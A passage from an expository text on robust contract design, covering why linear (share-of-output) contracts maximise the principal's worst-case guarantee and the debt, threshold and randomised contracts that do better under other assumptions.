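Carroll proves the theorem by turning an arbitrary contract into a linear one whose guarantee is at least as high. He can ignore contracts that guarantee nothing, or less than the principal would get by paying nothing.

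The contract w is a curve on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis. The curve may rise and fall. Each action's average output and average payment give a point in the curve's convex hull, the region inside a string pulled tight around the curve. Since unknown actions can have any distribution of output, the agent may have an action at any point in the hull.

Let V be the most the agent can earn from the known actions under w. Because costs are never negative, the agent never chooses an action below the horizontal line at height V. The principal's profit is output minus payment, so it falls as the point moves left or up. Her worst case, Q, is where the line meets the left edge of the hull. Q cannot lie above the line, because a slightly higher chance of zero output would then reduce her profit further while still paying the agent more than V.

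Since Q is on the edge of the hull, a straight line passes through it with the whole hull on one side. Carroll shows that this line has a slope α between zero and one. Let β be its height at zero output. Then w(y) ≤ αy + β for every output y, and β ≥ 0 because w(0) ≥ 0.

The line can itself serve as a contract, w′(y) = αy + β. It pays at least as much as w for every output, so the agent can earn at least V from the known actions. If his average payment under w′ is p, the average output is (p − β)/α, and the principal's profit is

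(p − β)/α − p = ((1 − α)p − β)/α.

This profit rises with p, and p is at least V. At Q, which is on the line, the payment is exactly V, so the formula with p = V gives the guarantee of the original contract. The guarantee of w′ is therefore at least as high. The agent receives β whatever he does, so dropping it leaves his choice unchanged, saves the principal β, and leaves the linear contract αy. The guarantee varies continuously with the share, so some share between 0 and 1 gives the highest guarantee, and no contract of any kind has a higher one.

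For the bonus of 50, the hull is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 50) and (200, 50). The worst case is the point (25, 12.5), a free action that reaches 100 one time in four. This point is on the edge from (0, 0) to (100, 50), so the supporting line is the contract that pays half the output. Replacing the bonus with this contract raises the payment for an output of 200 from 50 to 100. Output never reaches 200 in the worst case, so the higher payment costs the principal nothing there. But it raises the known action's value to the agent from 12.5 to 25, and the principal's guarantee also rises from 12.5 to 25.

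Carroll also gives a shorter proof, which Lucas Maestri suggested to him. It starts with the known action the agent would choose under w and calculates the fraction of that action's expected output that w would pay him. The principal then offers him that fraction as a share of output. Suppose that under this share he prefers an unknown action with only a fraction λ of the known action's expected output. Under w, he might have an action that costs the same as this unknown one, copies the known one with probability λ, and otherwise produces nothing. He would choose it, and the principal would earn no more from it than she earns under the share. The share's guarantee is therefore at least as high as that of w. For the bonus of 50, this method gives a share of 37.5 percent, which guarantees 20.8.

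Maestri's argument is hard to extend to contracts that depend on several measurements. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) gives a proof by linear-programming duality that also covers these contracts. The theorem compares single contracts. Carroll proves that offering a menu of contracts cannot raise the guarantee, but later work showed that a lottery over contracts can.

Other contracts sometimes do as well as the best linear one. If the known action yields either 200 or nothing, the principal can also guarantee 25 by paying 100 for an output of 200 and nothing for anything less. This contract differs from a half share only at outputs the known action never produces. Carroll rules out such ties with a condition he calls full support, which requires that every known action, apart from doing nothing, can produce every possible output. Under this condition, replacing a nonlinear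 contract with the supporting line strictly increases what the agent can earn from the known actions, and with it the principal's guarantee, so every optimal contract is linear.

### How many unknown actions the theorem needs

Carroll points out that the worst case for any contract needs only one action beyond the known ones. A principal who is sure the agent has at most one unknown action would therefore choose the same contract. This matters because the theorem's uncertainty set includes agents with implausibly many actions, and a principal might reasonably refuse to plan for them.

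Carroll's result still requires that this one unknown action could take any form. If the principal knew that every unknown action produced at least 90 on average, giving the agent a quarter share would guarantee her 67.5 instead of nothing, while giving the agent half would guarantee her only 45. Carroll does not expect his result to hold if the unknown actions must resemble the known ones.

The principal need not be sure of any particular action either. Suppose she knows that the agent can produce either 100 at a cost of 25 or 60 at a cost of 5, but not which. The guarantee from any share then depends on the action that would earn the agent less. Her best choice is to give him a half share, under which either action earns him 25 and she is guaranteed 25. If she knew he had both actions, she could guarantee herself 30.4. Carroll shows that a linear contract remains optimal in cases like this,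 as long as the agent might also have one additional action of any kind.

### Limited liability and the agent's other demands

Without limited liability, the principal would sell the enterprise to the agent for 75. If he has some savings but less than 75, she can sell him part of it. An agent with 25 can pay 25 in advance for a half share, which raises her guarantee from 25 to 50. An agent with 50 can buy a three-quarter share, which raises her guarantee to 66.7.

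An agent may also refuse to work unless he expects a minimum profit. Carroll proves that a linear contract is still best if some known action must leave the agent at least a fixed amount after costs. In the running example, a half share leaves him 25. If he insists on 35, the principal could add a fixed payment of 10, but this would reduce her guarantee to 15. Raising his share to 60 percent also leaves him 35, but it guarantees her 23.3 because the larger share gives him a stronger reason to produce more.

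Some actions may benefit the agent directly, which amounts to a negative cost. If his private benefit from any action is at most b, Carroll's formulas still apply once b is added to every cost. With b = 11, the best share in the running example rises to √(36/100), or 60 percent, and the principal's guaranteed profit falls to 16. If b is 75 or more, no contract guarantees her any profit, so the theorem doesn't help against an agent who might be able to steal the entire output. Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, discusses managers who spend their company's money on jets or a new headquarters, and concludes that owners have to monitor such spending directly.

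Dropping risk neutrality changes the form of the contract more than the reasoning behind it. If the principal and the agent instead maximise expected utility, and the principal knows both utility functions, Carroll finds that the best contract is affine in utilities, so the agent's pay is generally not a fixed share of output.

### What the principal knows about costs

The free actions in the worst cases are unrealistic, since producing a lot usually takes some effort. Carroll therefore lets the principal know a minimum cost for each level of expected output. A linear contract is still best if this minimum cost is convex, meaning that each extra unit of expected output raises it by at least as much as the one before.

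The guarantee rises, however, if every unit of expected output costs the agent at least 0.1. With a half share, he gains at most 0.4 per unit after costs, so an unknown action must yield at least 62.5 on average to earn him the 25 he could get from the known action. The principal's guarantee is then 31.25 instead of 25. She can raise it to 31.5 by reducing his share to about 47 percent.

The minimum cost may also depend on how reliable the output is. If the principal knows that reliably high output costs more to produce than erratic output with the same average, the best contract can be quadratic in output. In Carroll's general result, the minimum cost can depend on the averages of several measurements, such as output, its square or hours worked, and the best contract is a weighted sum of those measurements plus a constant.

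### Earlier explanations of linear contracts

Economists had long wondered why so many real contracts pay a fixed share or rate when their models recommended something more complicated. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes an extreme case found by James Mirrlees. Output equals effort plus normally distributed noise, and the agent is risk-averse. The principal can do almost as well as if she could see his effort by paying a fixed wage and punishing him severely if output falls below a very low threshold. Output that low is much more likely if he has been idle, and a hard-working agent almost never suffers the punishment.

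Such a scheme is possible because the agent chooses only one number, his effort, while the principal can set a separate payment for every output. Holmström calls the result extremely unrealistic. For instance, a salesperson with a monthly target can track her progress during the month. If she is far from the target near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she may delay sales so that they count toward the next month's target. A fixed commission removes this temptation because every sale earns her the same amount.

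Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, built a model around this idea. Their agent adjusts his effort as results come in, and he has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that his attitude to a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. The best contract pays him a linear function of his total results. In the simplest version, which Holmström's lecture presents, his share is

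α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures his risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise and c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. A noisier measure of performance leads to a smaller share. In Carroll's model noise makes no difference to the share, because the agent does not mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the optimality of linear contracts in their model partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which let him exploit a complicated contract. Carroll thinks the real cause is that the agent's problem looks the same at every moment. With constant absolute risk aversion, the best incentives for the remaining time do not depend on past results. The principal in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows the agent's preferences, his costs and the amount of noise. They suspected that robustness explained the popularity of linear contracts, but that no traditional Bayesian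 model could show this convincingly. Carroll offers his theorem as an answer to this problem.

Diamond (1998) came closer to Carroll's argument. In his model, a manager decides whether to make an effort and then chooses among the business strategies that the effort makes available. A nonlinear contract can lead him to choose the wrong strategy, and the loss is proportional to the firm's profits. Rewarding better evidence of effort can save the owners only an amount proportional to the cost of that effort. The best contract is therefore close to linear when effort costs little compared with profits, as in a firm that earns billions. This result requires that the manager can shift probability between outcomes in every direction. If he cannot, several contracts may lead him to the same strategy, and the owners can pick whichever induces effort most cheaply.

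Diamond also considers an agent who can rearrange the probabilities in any way that leaves average output unchanged, whether or not he works. A linear contract then costs the principal no more than any other. In the earlier example, where the agent succeeds one time in ten when idle, a share of 31.25 percent was enough to make him work. Paying him only for one very high output would cost just as much, because he would gamble on reaching it even without working.

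In that model, the principal knows exactly what the agent can do, and many contracts are equally good. Carroll's principal only thinks the agent might have such options, yet under full support only linear contracts are optimal. Holmström calls Carroll's paper especially elegant but considers it less tractable so far than his own model with Milgrom.

Few people who write contracts calculate worst cases, but Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, suggests that the theorem may still help explain why linear contracts are common, because it shows that they guarantee a profit even when the principal knows very little about the agent. Bonuses can also guarantee a profit, so this explanation depends on linear contracts guaranteeing the most. It is weaker where full support fails and other contracts guarantee just as much.

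The theorem supports a linear contract only with the maxmin share. Economists often assume that the principal knows the agent's technology and restrict her to linear contracts for convenience. Carroll warns that his result does not justify this practice, because the best share for a known technology generally differs from the maxmin share. In the running example, the best share is a quarter if the known actions are the only ones, and a half if there may be others.

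## When is the worst-case contract something other than a share of output?

Whether the principal should offer a share of output depends on what she does not know. In Carroll's model, where she should, she knows some of the agent's actions fully and the rest not at all. She might instead know a little about every action, or have watched the agent work under an earlier contract.

### Knowing only average outputs

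Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that a linear contract again has the highest guarantee when the principal knows only the cost and average output of every action. Under a linear contract, the agent's expected pay depends only on these averages, so the principal can work out exactly which action he will choose and what she will earn on average.

In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7, the cheaper effort produces 4 on average and the costlier one 6. When the principal knew the full distributions, her best contract paid 3 for the outcome worth 7 and earned her 3.5. If she knows only the averages, she has to consider that the cheaper effort might yield 7 with probability 4/7 and nothing otherwise. Under the same contract, the agent would then gain 0.71 from the cheaper effort and could gain as little as 0.5 from the costlier one, in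 which case he would choose the cheaper effort and leave her with 2.29. The best share of output still earns her 3.

A short proof comes from Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Take any contract and draw a straight line through its payments for zero output and for the highest possible output. Now suppose that every action yields only those two outputs, in the proportions that give the right average. The line and the original contract then pay the agent the same for every action, so he makes the same choice and the principal earns the same. Under the line, she would earn that amount whatever the distributions were, so the original contract cannot guarantee her more. She can then drop any fixed payment from the line, which leaves a linear contract. (If the original contract pays less for the highest output than for none, she does at least as well by paying nothing.)

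The share in this theorem is the one that earns the most given the known averages. In the running example, that share is a quarter instead of Carroll's half. The theorem therefore supports the common practice of picking the best share for a known technology, which Carroll's does not. But it assumes that the principal knows every average exactly and nothing about the spread, and a principal with enough experience to know the averages that well would normally have learned something about the spread too.

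*Combinatorial Contracts* (2021) extends the theorem to an agent who can take several actions at once, provided the principal knows the average output of every combination. Zuo extends it to an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, each with its own measured result. The best contract then pays a fixed rate per unit of each result. With several results there is no longer a single line between a lowest and a highest outcome, so Zuo uses a different argument:

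1. For each effort, find the highest average pay that any distribution with the right averages could give the agent under the original contract.
2. Pick the effort for which this pay exceeds the agent's cost by the most.
3. At that effort, an affine contract touches the original one from above and also makes the effort the agent's best choice.
4. Under some distribution, the original contract induces the same effort and costs the principal just as much, so its guarantee is no higher.

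This argument assumes that each extra unit of effort costs the agent more than the one before.

### Two conditions that make linear contracts optimal

The unknown-actions theorem and the known-averages theorem have a common structure, which Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, set out to identify. They describe the principal's uncertainty by a list, for each contract, of the output distributions that she thinks might result from it. A linear contract has the highest guarantee if these lists satisfy two conditions:

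- Richness: if a distribution might result from a contract, so might any other distribution with the same average output and at least as high an average payment.
- Responsiveness: suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution that might have resulted, and no more for some distribution that could not have. Then that distribution cannot result from the new contract either.

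Richness means that the agent may be able to exploit any nonlinearity in the payment rule, and responsiveness means that he reacts to average pay in the usual way.

To see why the conditions are enough, take any contract with a positive guarantee, and let μ and ν be the average output and average payment in its worst case. No possible response gives the agent a larger fraction of output than ν/μ. If one did, a version of it that sometimes produced nothing could have average output μ and an average payment above ν. By Richness, that version would also be possible, and it would leave the principal with less than her guarantee.

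Suppose the principal instead offers the share ν/μ. A scaled-down copy of the worst case, which produces nothing part of the time, would have left her with less than her guarantee, so it was not possible under the old contract. The share pays no more than the old contract for this copy, and at least as much for every response that was possible, so by Responsiveness the copy is still impossible. Every other distribution with the same average output is also impossible, because the share pays the same for all of them. Average output is therefore at least μ, and she keeps at least μ − ν, as before.

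Walton and Carroll verify both conditions, Responsiveness and Richness, for Carroll's original model. Both also hold when the principal knows only the average output of each action, because each action may then have any output distribution with that average, and the agent still picks the action that pays him the most after costs. If the principal knows the agent's actions completely, Responsiveness holds but Richness fails, and a bonus can do better for the principal than any share of output.

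### Hiring through a supervisor

Walton and Carroll extend the framework from a single worker to a firm, in which the principal pays a supervisor who then writes a contract for the agent. A linear contract is still best for the principal if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, or if the supervisor is uncertain but may know of more actions than the principal does. It may not be best if the principal is sure that the supervisor knows exactly as much as she does.

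In their example, the agent can certainly produce 105 at a cost of 50 or 75 at a cost of 32. The supervisor also follows the maxmin criterion, and so gives the agent a share of the principal's payment. The principal's best linear contract gives the supervisor two-thirds of output. The supervisor can secure 2 by basing the agent's share on the smaller task, but only 1.68 by basing it on the larger one. The supervisor therefore chooses the smaller task and passes on 80 percent of the payment, which guarantees the principal 5.

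Suppose the principal instead pays 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output. The smaller task is then worthless to the supervisor, who bases the agent's share on the larger one and passes on about 85 percent. This gives the agent a stronger incentive to produce and raises the principal's guarantee to 5.42. Responsiveness fails here because also paying for the smaller task would change the supervisor's aim and weaken the agent's incentives. The contract does not work against a supervisor who may know of other actions, such as one that occasionally yields 105 and otherwise nothing.

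Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse, which assumes a stronger form of Richness. If Responsiveness fails between two contracts, and the second is a serious candidate for the best contract, then for some way of valuing the outcomes, a nonlinear contract guarantees the principal more than any linear one.

### Imprecise probabilities

The principal may have a rough idea of each action's output distribution. Yu and Kong (2020), in *Robust Contract Designs*, assume that the distribution's parameters lie in an ellipsoid, and they require the agent's incentives to hold at every point in it. For a risk-neutral agent, they find that the best contract is affine, with a base payment plus a fixed share of output, and that no other contract type is robust to this uncertainty.

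In *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, Dumav and Khan (2018) conclude that a linear contract is always optimal in a model where the agent, like the principal, is unsure of the probabilities. Both parties associate each action with a set of possible distributions and judge it by the worst one. The agent's sets lie inside the principal's, since he knows the work at least as well as she does. Under a linear contract, both fear low output, but under a nonlinear contract they can fear different things. With a bonus for reaching a target, he fears missing it, while she may fear paying for output that only just reaches it.

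That conclusion is too general. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7, if each action follows its known distribution with probability 99.5 percent and an unknown one otherwise, a bonus of 3.1 for the outcome worth 7 still makes the agent choose the costlier effort. The bonus guarantees the principal about 3.4, while no share of output guarantees her more than 3. Using a share to align the two parties' worst-case concerns is worthwhile only if the imprecision is large enough to disrupt a better-targeted contract.

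Dumav and Khan's formula can set the agent's share too high. The formula is √(c/E[y]), as in Carroll's model, but with the lowest plausible average output in place of the known one. If the working agent in the running example might average anything from 64 to 100, the formula gives him 62.5 percent, which leaves the principal 24 when output averages 64. But if idling yields almost nothing, a share of about 40 percent is enough to make him work, and it guarantees her about 39. The gap arises because the formula comes from a lower bound on her guarantee, which is far from tight in this example.

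Zhang (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Principal Agent Problems and Optimality of Contracts*, makes no assumption about which distributions over types the principal considers. He finds that affine contracts are optimal when one type is both the least productive and the least efficient and the surplus function is also convex, as it is when agents' marginal costs fall with practice. Affine contracts tend to do worse when each extra unit of output is harder to produce than the last, as in a congested service.

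### Learning from contracts already tried

A principal who does not know any of the agent's costs may still have seen how he responded to earlier contracts. *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022) supposes that she knows the output distribution he chose under each of K contracts. She infers only that each choice was his best one under that contract. If she has seen only one contract and it was profitable, she can do no better than keep it.

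Suppose the principal has been paying the agent half of output, and output has averaged 100. If a new contract pays less on average for the same work, the agent might stop working, because his old pay may only just have covered his costs. If it pays more, she might get the same work at a higher price. If it pays the same on average but spreads the payments differently, it must pay more than the old contract at some output. The agent may have a free action with a small chance of producing that output, and he would prefer this action to his current work only under the new contract.

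Carroll's solution applies again when the principal has some knowledge of the agent's costs. If she knows that the work costs him at most 4, the maxmin contract gives him 20 percent of output and guarantees her 64, compared with the 50 she earns now. Changing the contract is worthwhile as long as she knows that his cost is below about 8.6.

Seeing a second contract can also help, because the two responses together limit how far the costs of the two actions can differ. Write vᵢⱼ for the average payment that contract i makes for the agent's response to contract j. The difference between the costs of the two responses must then lie in a range of width

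φ = v₁₁ + v₂₂ − v₁₂ − v₂₁.

When φ is small, the principal may be able to improve on both contracts by mixing one of them with the contract that gives the agent all the output.

Suppose the principal's first contract paid the agent 6 for reaching an output of 100. He produced exactly 100, and she kept 94. Her second contract paid 56 for reaching 100 and a further 4 for reaching 150. He produced 150, and she kept 90. Here φ = 6 + 60 − 6 − 56 = 4, so she knows that producing 150 costs him at most 4 more than producing 100. The second contract was expensive, but she learned from it that a small extra payment is enough to raise his output from 100 to 150.

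Let μ₂ be the average output under the second contract. The formula of Antic and Georgiadis gives the first contract a weight of 1 − √(φ/(μ₂ − v₁₂)) = 1 − √(4/144) = 5/6. The mixture pays 21.67 for an output of 100 and 30 for 150. It guarantees the principal (√144 − √4)² = 100, more than she earned from either contract. In the worst case, the agent has another action that yields 150 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, so average output is 125 and she pays the agent 25 on average.

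When the principal has tried more than two contracts, the best new contract is still a mixture of those contracts and the one that gives the agent all the output, but it is harder to compute. If she has tried exactly two contracts and both were linear, mixing never helps, and she should keep the more profitable one. A firm that experiments only with its commission rate therefore gains less information it can safely use than a firm that also tries a bonus.

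Antic and Georgiadis applied the method to an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, in which people earned points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. Seven groups, each with more than 500 people, worked under different payment schemes. The average score was 1,521 points with no incentive pay, 2,029 with one cent per hundred points, and 2,175 with ten cents per hundred. Two groups worked for a bonus of 40 or 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points. Antic and Georgiadis treated every subset of the seven schemes as the known contracts and tried many values for a point. In every case, the best contract was the most profitable one in the subset.

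They suggest this may explain why firms rarely experiment with pay and why similar firms keep quite different schemes. The experiment also shows how cautious the criterion is. A principal who has seen only one scheme keeps it because she fears the agent will produce nothing if she pays less, yet the participants did most of the work without any incentive pay.

### An agent with unknown beliefs

So far, the agent has known at least as much about output as the principal. *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a principal who trusts her own view of how effort affects output but does not know the agent's view. Both know the cost of each effort and its average output. They may disagree about how output varies around that average, and the agent chooses his effort according to his own beliefs.

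In Rosenthal's example, output can be anything from 0 to 160. Low effort costs the agent nothing and produces 40 on average, medium effort costs 5 and produces 80, and high effort costs 20 and produces 120. The principal believes that each effort produces exactly its average. To be sure of high effort, she has to pay at least three-eighths of output, because moving from medium to high effort raises output by 40 and costs the agent another 15. Paying exactly three-eighths leaves her 75. Rosenthal proves that a linear contract is always the cheapest way to make every type choose the same effort.

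The principal can do better if she does not insist on a single effort level. Suppose she pays the agent all output above 80 and nothing below it. If he believes that output will equal its average, he expects to be paid 40 for high effort, which leaves him 20 after costs. Low effort can never look better than this, because at best he believes it has a one-in-four chance of producing 160, which is also worth 20 to him. He may choose medium effort if he believes it has a good chance of producing a very high output. By her own estimate, the principal then gets 80 and pays nothing, while with high effort she gets 120 and pays 40. She keeps 80 either way, 5 more than from the best share contract.

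Rosenthal proves that some linear bonus contract, which pays nothing up to a threshold and a fixed rate on output beyond it, is always optimal. To see why, we can start with any contract and the agent whose beliefs make it look least rewarding. We replace it with a contract that follows the straight line touching the original from below at the average output he would choose, and that pays nothing where the line is negative. The new contract never pays more than the old one. It is worth the same to this agent if he keeps to his choice, and it makes no other effort more attractive to anyone. The principal therefore faces no new responses and pays no more for the old ones.

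The threshold is less useful when very high outputs are possible. If output could reach 250, the agent might believe that low effort had a 16 percent chance of reaching it. Being paid everything above 80 would then make low effort worth 27 to him, more than the guaranteed expected payment of 20 from high effort. The principal's guarantee would fall to 40, and the best contract would again be the three-eighths share. Rosenthal shows that linear contracts are optimal whenever the range of possible outputs extends far enough on both sides of the range of averages. A full range a little over four times as wide as the range of averages is enough if it extends equally far on both sides.

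### An agent who searches

In Carroll's model, the agent takes a single action. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) changes only this assumption, letting the agent try one project, see the result and then try another, as an inventor or a drug developer can. Each project has a cost and an unknown result that the agent learns only by exploring it. He may explore as many projects as he likes and then hands over one result. For a principal who knows one of his projects and follows the maxmin criterion, the best contract is now a form of debt.

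Suppose the known project yields 200 or nothing with equal probability and costs 25 to explore, so its surplus is 75. With a half share, the agent would receive 100 if the project succeeded. If he already has a result that pays him 50, exploring only just covers its cost, because he has an even chance of gaining another 50. So if he has a free, safe project that yields slightly more than 100, he delivers that result and stops. The principal gets about 50, and no other share guarantees her more. With a share of 40 percent, for instance, a safe result of about 75 is enough to stop him, and she keeps 45.

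Under a debt contract, the principal takes all the output up to a fixed level and the agent keeps the rest. If the level is 150, the known project pays him 50 half the time, which just covers his cost, and pays her 75 on average. He would drop it for a safe project only if the safe project yields more than 150, in which case she receives the full 150. Her guarantee is therefore 75, the entire surplus of the known project. No contract could guarantee more, because the agent may have no other projects.

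The same debt contract would guarantee nothing in Carroll's model, where the agent might give up the known project for a free action with a tiny chance of yielding 200. An agent who searches can try the gamble first and still explore the known project if it fails, so the gamble doesn't hurt the principal. The risk to her is that he finds a safe, mediocre result and ends the search early. Debt discourages this because, unlike a share, it pays him nothing for such a result.

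Debt of 150 is one of many optimal contracts. Durandard and colleagues show that a contract is optimal exactly when its average payment for the known project equals the cost of exploring that project and, whenever it pays the agent, it leaves the principal at least the known surplus. In the example, the principal could also pay the agent half of everything above 100, or a bonus of 50 for a result of 200. Any of these contracts is at least as good for her as selling the enterprise for 75, and none requires the agent to pay in advance.

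Further assumptions narrow the choice. If the agent can draw repeatedly from the same project, only pure debt is optimal, and he keeps drawing until a result exceeds the debt level. If the principal also has to make an effort, she needs a stake in high results, so the best contract combines debt with a share of results above the debt level. If she knows several of the agent's projects, she may no longer be able to secure the full surplus, but the best contract still pays nothing for the lowest results.

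Antic and Georgiadis report a related result by Antic for a one-time choice of action. If the principal also knows a distribution that sets a lower bound on output, the best contract is a mixture of debt and a share of output.

### A risk-averse agent

A fixed share of output doesn't align the two parties when the agent values extra money less the more he has. In Carroll's extension to risk aversion, the principal's utility must be an increasing linear function of the agent's. Suppose the agent values each unit of pay at 1 up to 50 and at 0.5 beyond that, and the principal wants her profit to equal his utility from pay. She then pays him half of the first 100 units of output and two-thirds of the rest. If output is 160, he receives 90, which is worth 70 to him, and she keeps 70.

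Yu and Kong find a similar pattern under parameter uncertainty. If the agent's utility consists of straight segments, the only optimal contract does too, and both its fixed payments and its commission rates increase from one segment to the next.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect when the agent searches. Durandard and colleagues recommend debt with a cap on the agent's earnings. Debt already protects the principal against mediocre results, so the principal only has to cover the agent's costs as cheaply as possible. The cap helps because it makes the payment vary less, and a risk-averse agent accepts a lower average payment in return.

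All these results assume that the principal knows how the agent feels about risk. Antic and Georgiadis expect that a principal who did not know this would be even more likely to do best by keeping a contract she had already tried.

### Matching the contract to the uncertainty

A principal can choose the form of a contract by asking what the agent might be able to change without her knowledge, then designing his pay so that any change he would want to make still protects her profit. If he can rearrange the risks around a known average, his pay should depend only on the average. If he can stop searching early, she should not pay him for the results that would tempt him to stop.

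This rule gives the form of the contract but not the amounts, which depend on what the principal knows. It can also be stricter than necessary. Rosenthal's principal could remove all doubt about the agent's effort with a share of output, but she earns more by tolerating some doubt where it costs her nothing. A principal who has seen only one contract and knows nothing about costs cannot tell which changes would be safe.

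| What the principal does not know | Best contract | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the agent's actions | Share of output | Any action that pays him well also brings her output |
| How output varies around known averages | Share of output | His pay depends only on the averages |
| Some of the agent's actions, when a supervisor who knows no more than she does hires him | Sometimes a nonlinear contract | It steers the supervisor towards the more productive task |
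| All costs, after one profitable contract | The same contract | Lower pay may stop the work, and higher pay may buy nothing extra |
| All costs, after several contracts | One of them, or a mixture that includes the contract giving away all output | Earlier choices limit what his costs can be |
| The agent's beliefs about how output varies | Share of output above a threshold | It costs less than making sure of a single effort |
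| The other projects of an agent who searches | Debt, sometimes with a share or a cap | He earns nothing by settling for a mediocre result |
| Some actions of a risk-averse agent | Pay that rises faster at higher outputs | Her profit keeps pace with his utility |

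## Can the principal guarantee more by randomising or by offering a choice of contracts?

In the running example, the best single contract for an agent who may have unknown actions is a half share, which guarantees the principal 25. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts cannot raise this guarantee, but drawing a contract at random can raise it to about 38.

### What knowing the technology is worth

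Carroll proves that a principal who learned the agent's technology before writing the contract could always beat the guarantee by at least a fixed amount, provided the best share is above zero. In the running example, a half share earns her as little as 25 only if the agent has a free action that produces just over 50. If she knew about that action, she would pay nothing and keep all the output.

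Carroll's proof depends on the cost c of the action the agent chooses under the half share. The action must leave him at least 25 after costs, so it produces at least 50 + 2c on average, and the principal earns at least 25 + c. If c is 12.5 or more, she earns at least 37.5 without changing the contract. If c is lower, she can offer the best share for that action, which guarantees her (√(50 + 2c) − √c)². This is 50 when the action is free and falls to 26.3 when it costs 12.5. If she knew the technology, she could therefore earn at least 26.3, whatever it was.

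### Why a menu does not help

With a menu, agents with different technologies could pick different contracts, so the principal might hope to gain some of this advantage without observing the technology. Carroll proves that she cannot. Take any menu, and let w₀ be the contract that an agent with only the known actions would pick from it. Suppose that w₀ on its own guaranteed less than the menu. Then there would be an agent with one extra action who, under w₀, would take that action and leave the principal with less than the menu's guarantee. If she offered him the whole menu:

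1. He could pick w₀ and take the extra action, which would earn him more than any known action does under w₀.
2. No other contract on the menu makes the known actions more rewarding than w₀ does, because an agent with only those actions would then have picked it. He therefore takes the extra action whichever contract he picks.
3. He picks the contract that pays him most for this action, so he receives at least as much as under w₀. Output is the same, so the principal earns no more than under w₀.

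She would then earn less than the menu's guarantee, which is a contradiction. In the running example, the principal would like to pay less than half of the output to an agent whose free action produces 51. But the half share pays him 25.5, and he will choose another contract only if it pays him at least as much.

### Mixing two shares

Carroll suspected that randomising would help, because a principal who knew the agent's technology could always do better than the guarantee. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) proves that it does whenever the best single share is above zero. The principal offers either that share or a slightly lower one, with equal probability, and the agent sees which one she has drawn before he acts.

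Suppose the two shares in the running example are 50 and 30 percent. Under the 50 percent share, the worst case is a free action that produces 50. Under the 30 percent share, the known action leaves the agent only 5, so the worst case is a free action that produces 16.7, of which the principal keeps 11.7. If both worst cases could occur together, she would average 18.3. But an agent with both free actions would always take the one that produces 50, because it pays him more under either share. The principal then keeps 25 or 35, depending on the share, so her guarantee is the average, 30.

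Kambhampati's argument works in this example as long as the lower share is above about 29 percent. If the lower share is 20 percent, the worst case is an action that produces 83.3 at a cost of 16.7. The agent earns 25 from this action under the half share, the same as from the known action, but nothing under the 20 percent share, so he may then stay idle. The principal then earns 41.7 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 20.8 on average.

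The agent also has to see the draw before he acts. A risk-neutral agent who had to act first would treat a lottery over 50 and 30 percent shares as a 40 percent share, which guarantees only 22.5. Kambhampati extends the result to risk-averse agents. The result depends on limited liability. Without it, the principal could guarantee 75 by selling the enterprise to the agent, and no lottery can guarantee more.

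### The best lottery

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best lottery. The principal draws a share α between zero and a maximum α\*, with density proportional to 1/(1 − α). This is the same form as the density of the regret lottery for the task worth 1. Let U₀(α) be the most the agent can earn after costs from the known actions when his share is α. The highest possible guarantee is the maximum over α of

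U₀(α)/(−ln(1 − α)),

and α\* is the share that attains it. In the running example, U₀(α) is 100α − 25 for shares above a quarter. The maximum share is then about 0.618, and the guarantee is 38.2.

To see why the lottery guarantees this much, note that the principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of output, which cancels the density. Her expected profit is therefore the area under the curve of average output against the agent's share, from zero to α\*, divided by −ln(1 − α\*). This area also measures what the agent would earn at the highest share. If his share rises slightly, his payoff rises by the increase times his output, and adding up these gains from a share of zero gives his payoff at α\*. The principal's expected profit is thus

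U(α\*)/(−ln(1 − α\*)),

where U(α\*) is the agent's payoff at the highest share under his true technology. Unknown actions can only increase this payoff. In the running example, the known action earns him 36.8 at the highest share, and dividing by 0.96 gives 38.2. (The formula for her profit assumes that he can do nothing at no cost. Otherwise she earns at least this much.)

The principal therefore earns exactly 38.2 on average if the agent has no unknown actions. About 30 percent of the time she draws a share below a quarter, and he stays idle. She would earn 50 from the same agent if she offered him a fixed half share.

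No other lottery guarantees more. Let v be 38.2, and consider an agent who can produce up to v for free and any larger amount q, up to 100, at a cost of

q − v − v ln(q/v).

Producing 100 costs the agent 25, so he has the known action. At output q, each extra unit costs him 1 − v/q. If his share α is at most α\*, he raises output until this cost equals α, and the principal keeps (1 − α)q = v. He produces 51 with a quarter share and 76 with a half share, and the principal keeps 38.2 in both cases.

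A nonlinear contract earns the principal no more from this agent. Suppose he chooses to produce q > v. He could lower his average output slightly by sometimes producing nothing, which would save him 1 − v/q per unit of output forgone. He will therefore choose q only if his average payment is at least q(1 − v/q) = q − v, which leaves the principal at most v.

The principal earns at most 38.2 from this agent under any contract, so she also earns at most 38.2 on average from any lottery over contracts. Menus do not help either, even if their entries are lotteries, because she earns at most 38.2 from whichever contract the agent ends up with. This answers a question that Carroll left open. It also gives the exact value of knowing the technology. With the lottery, she earns at least 38.2 on average against any technology, so she would earn at least that much from some share in it, and she could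 offer that share if she knew the technology.

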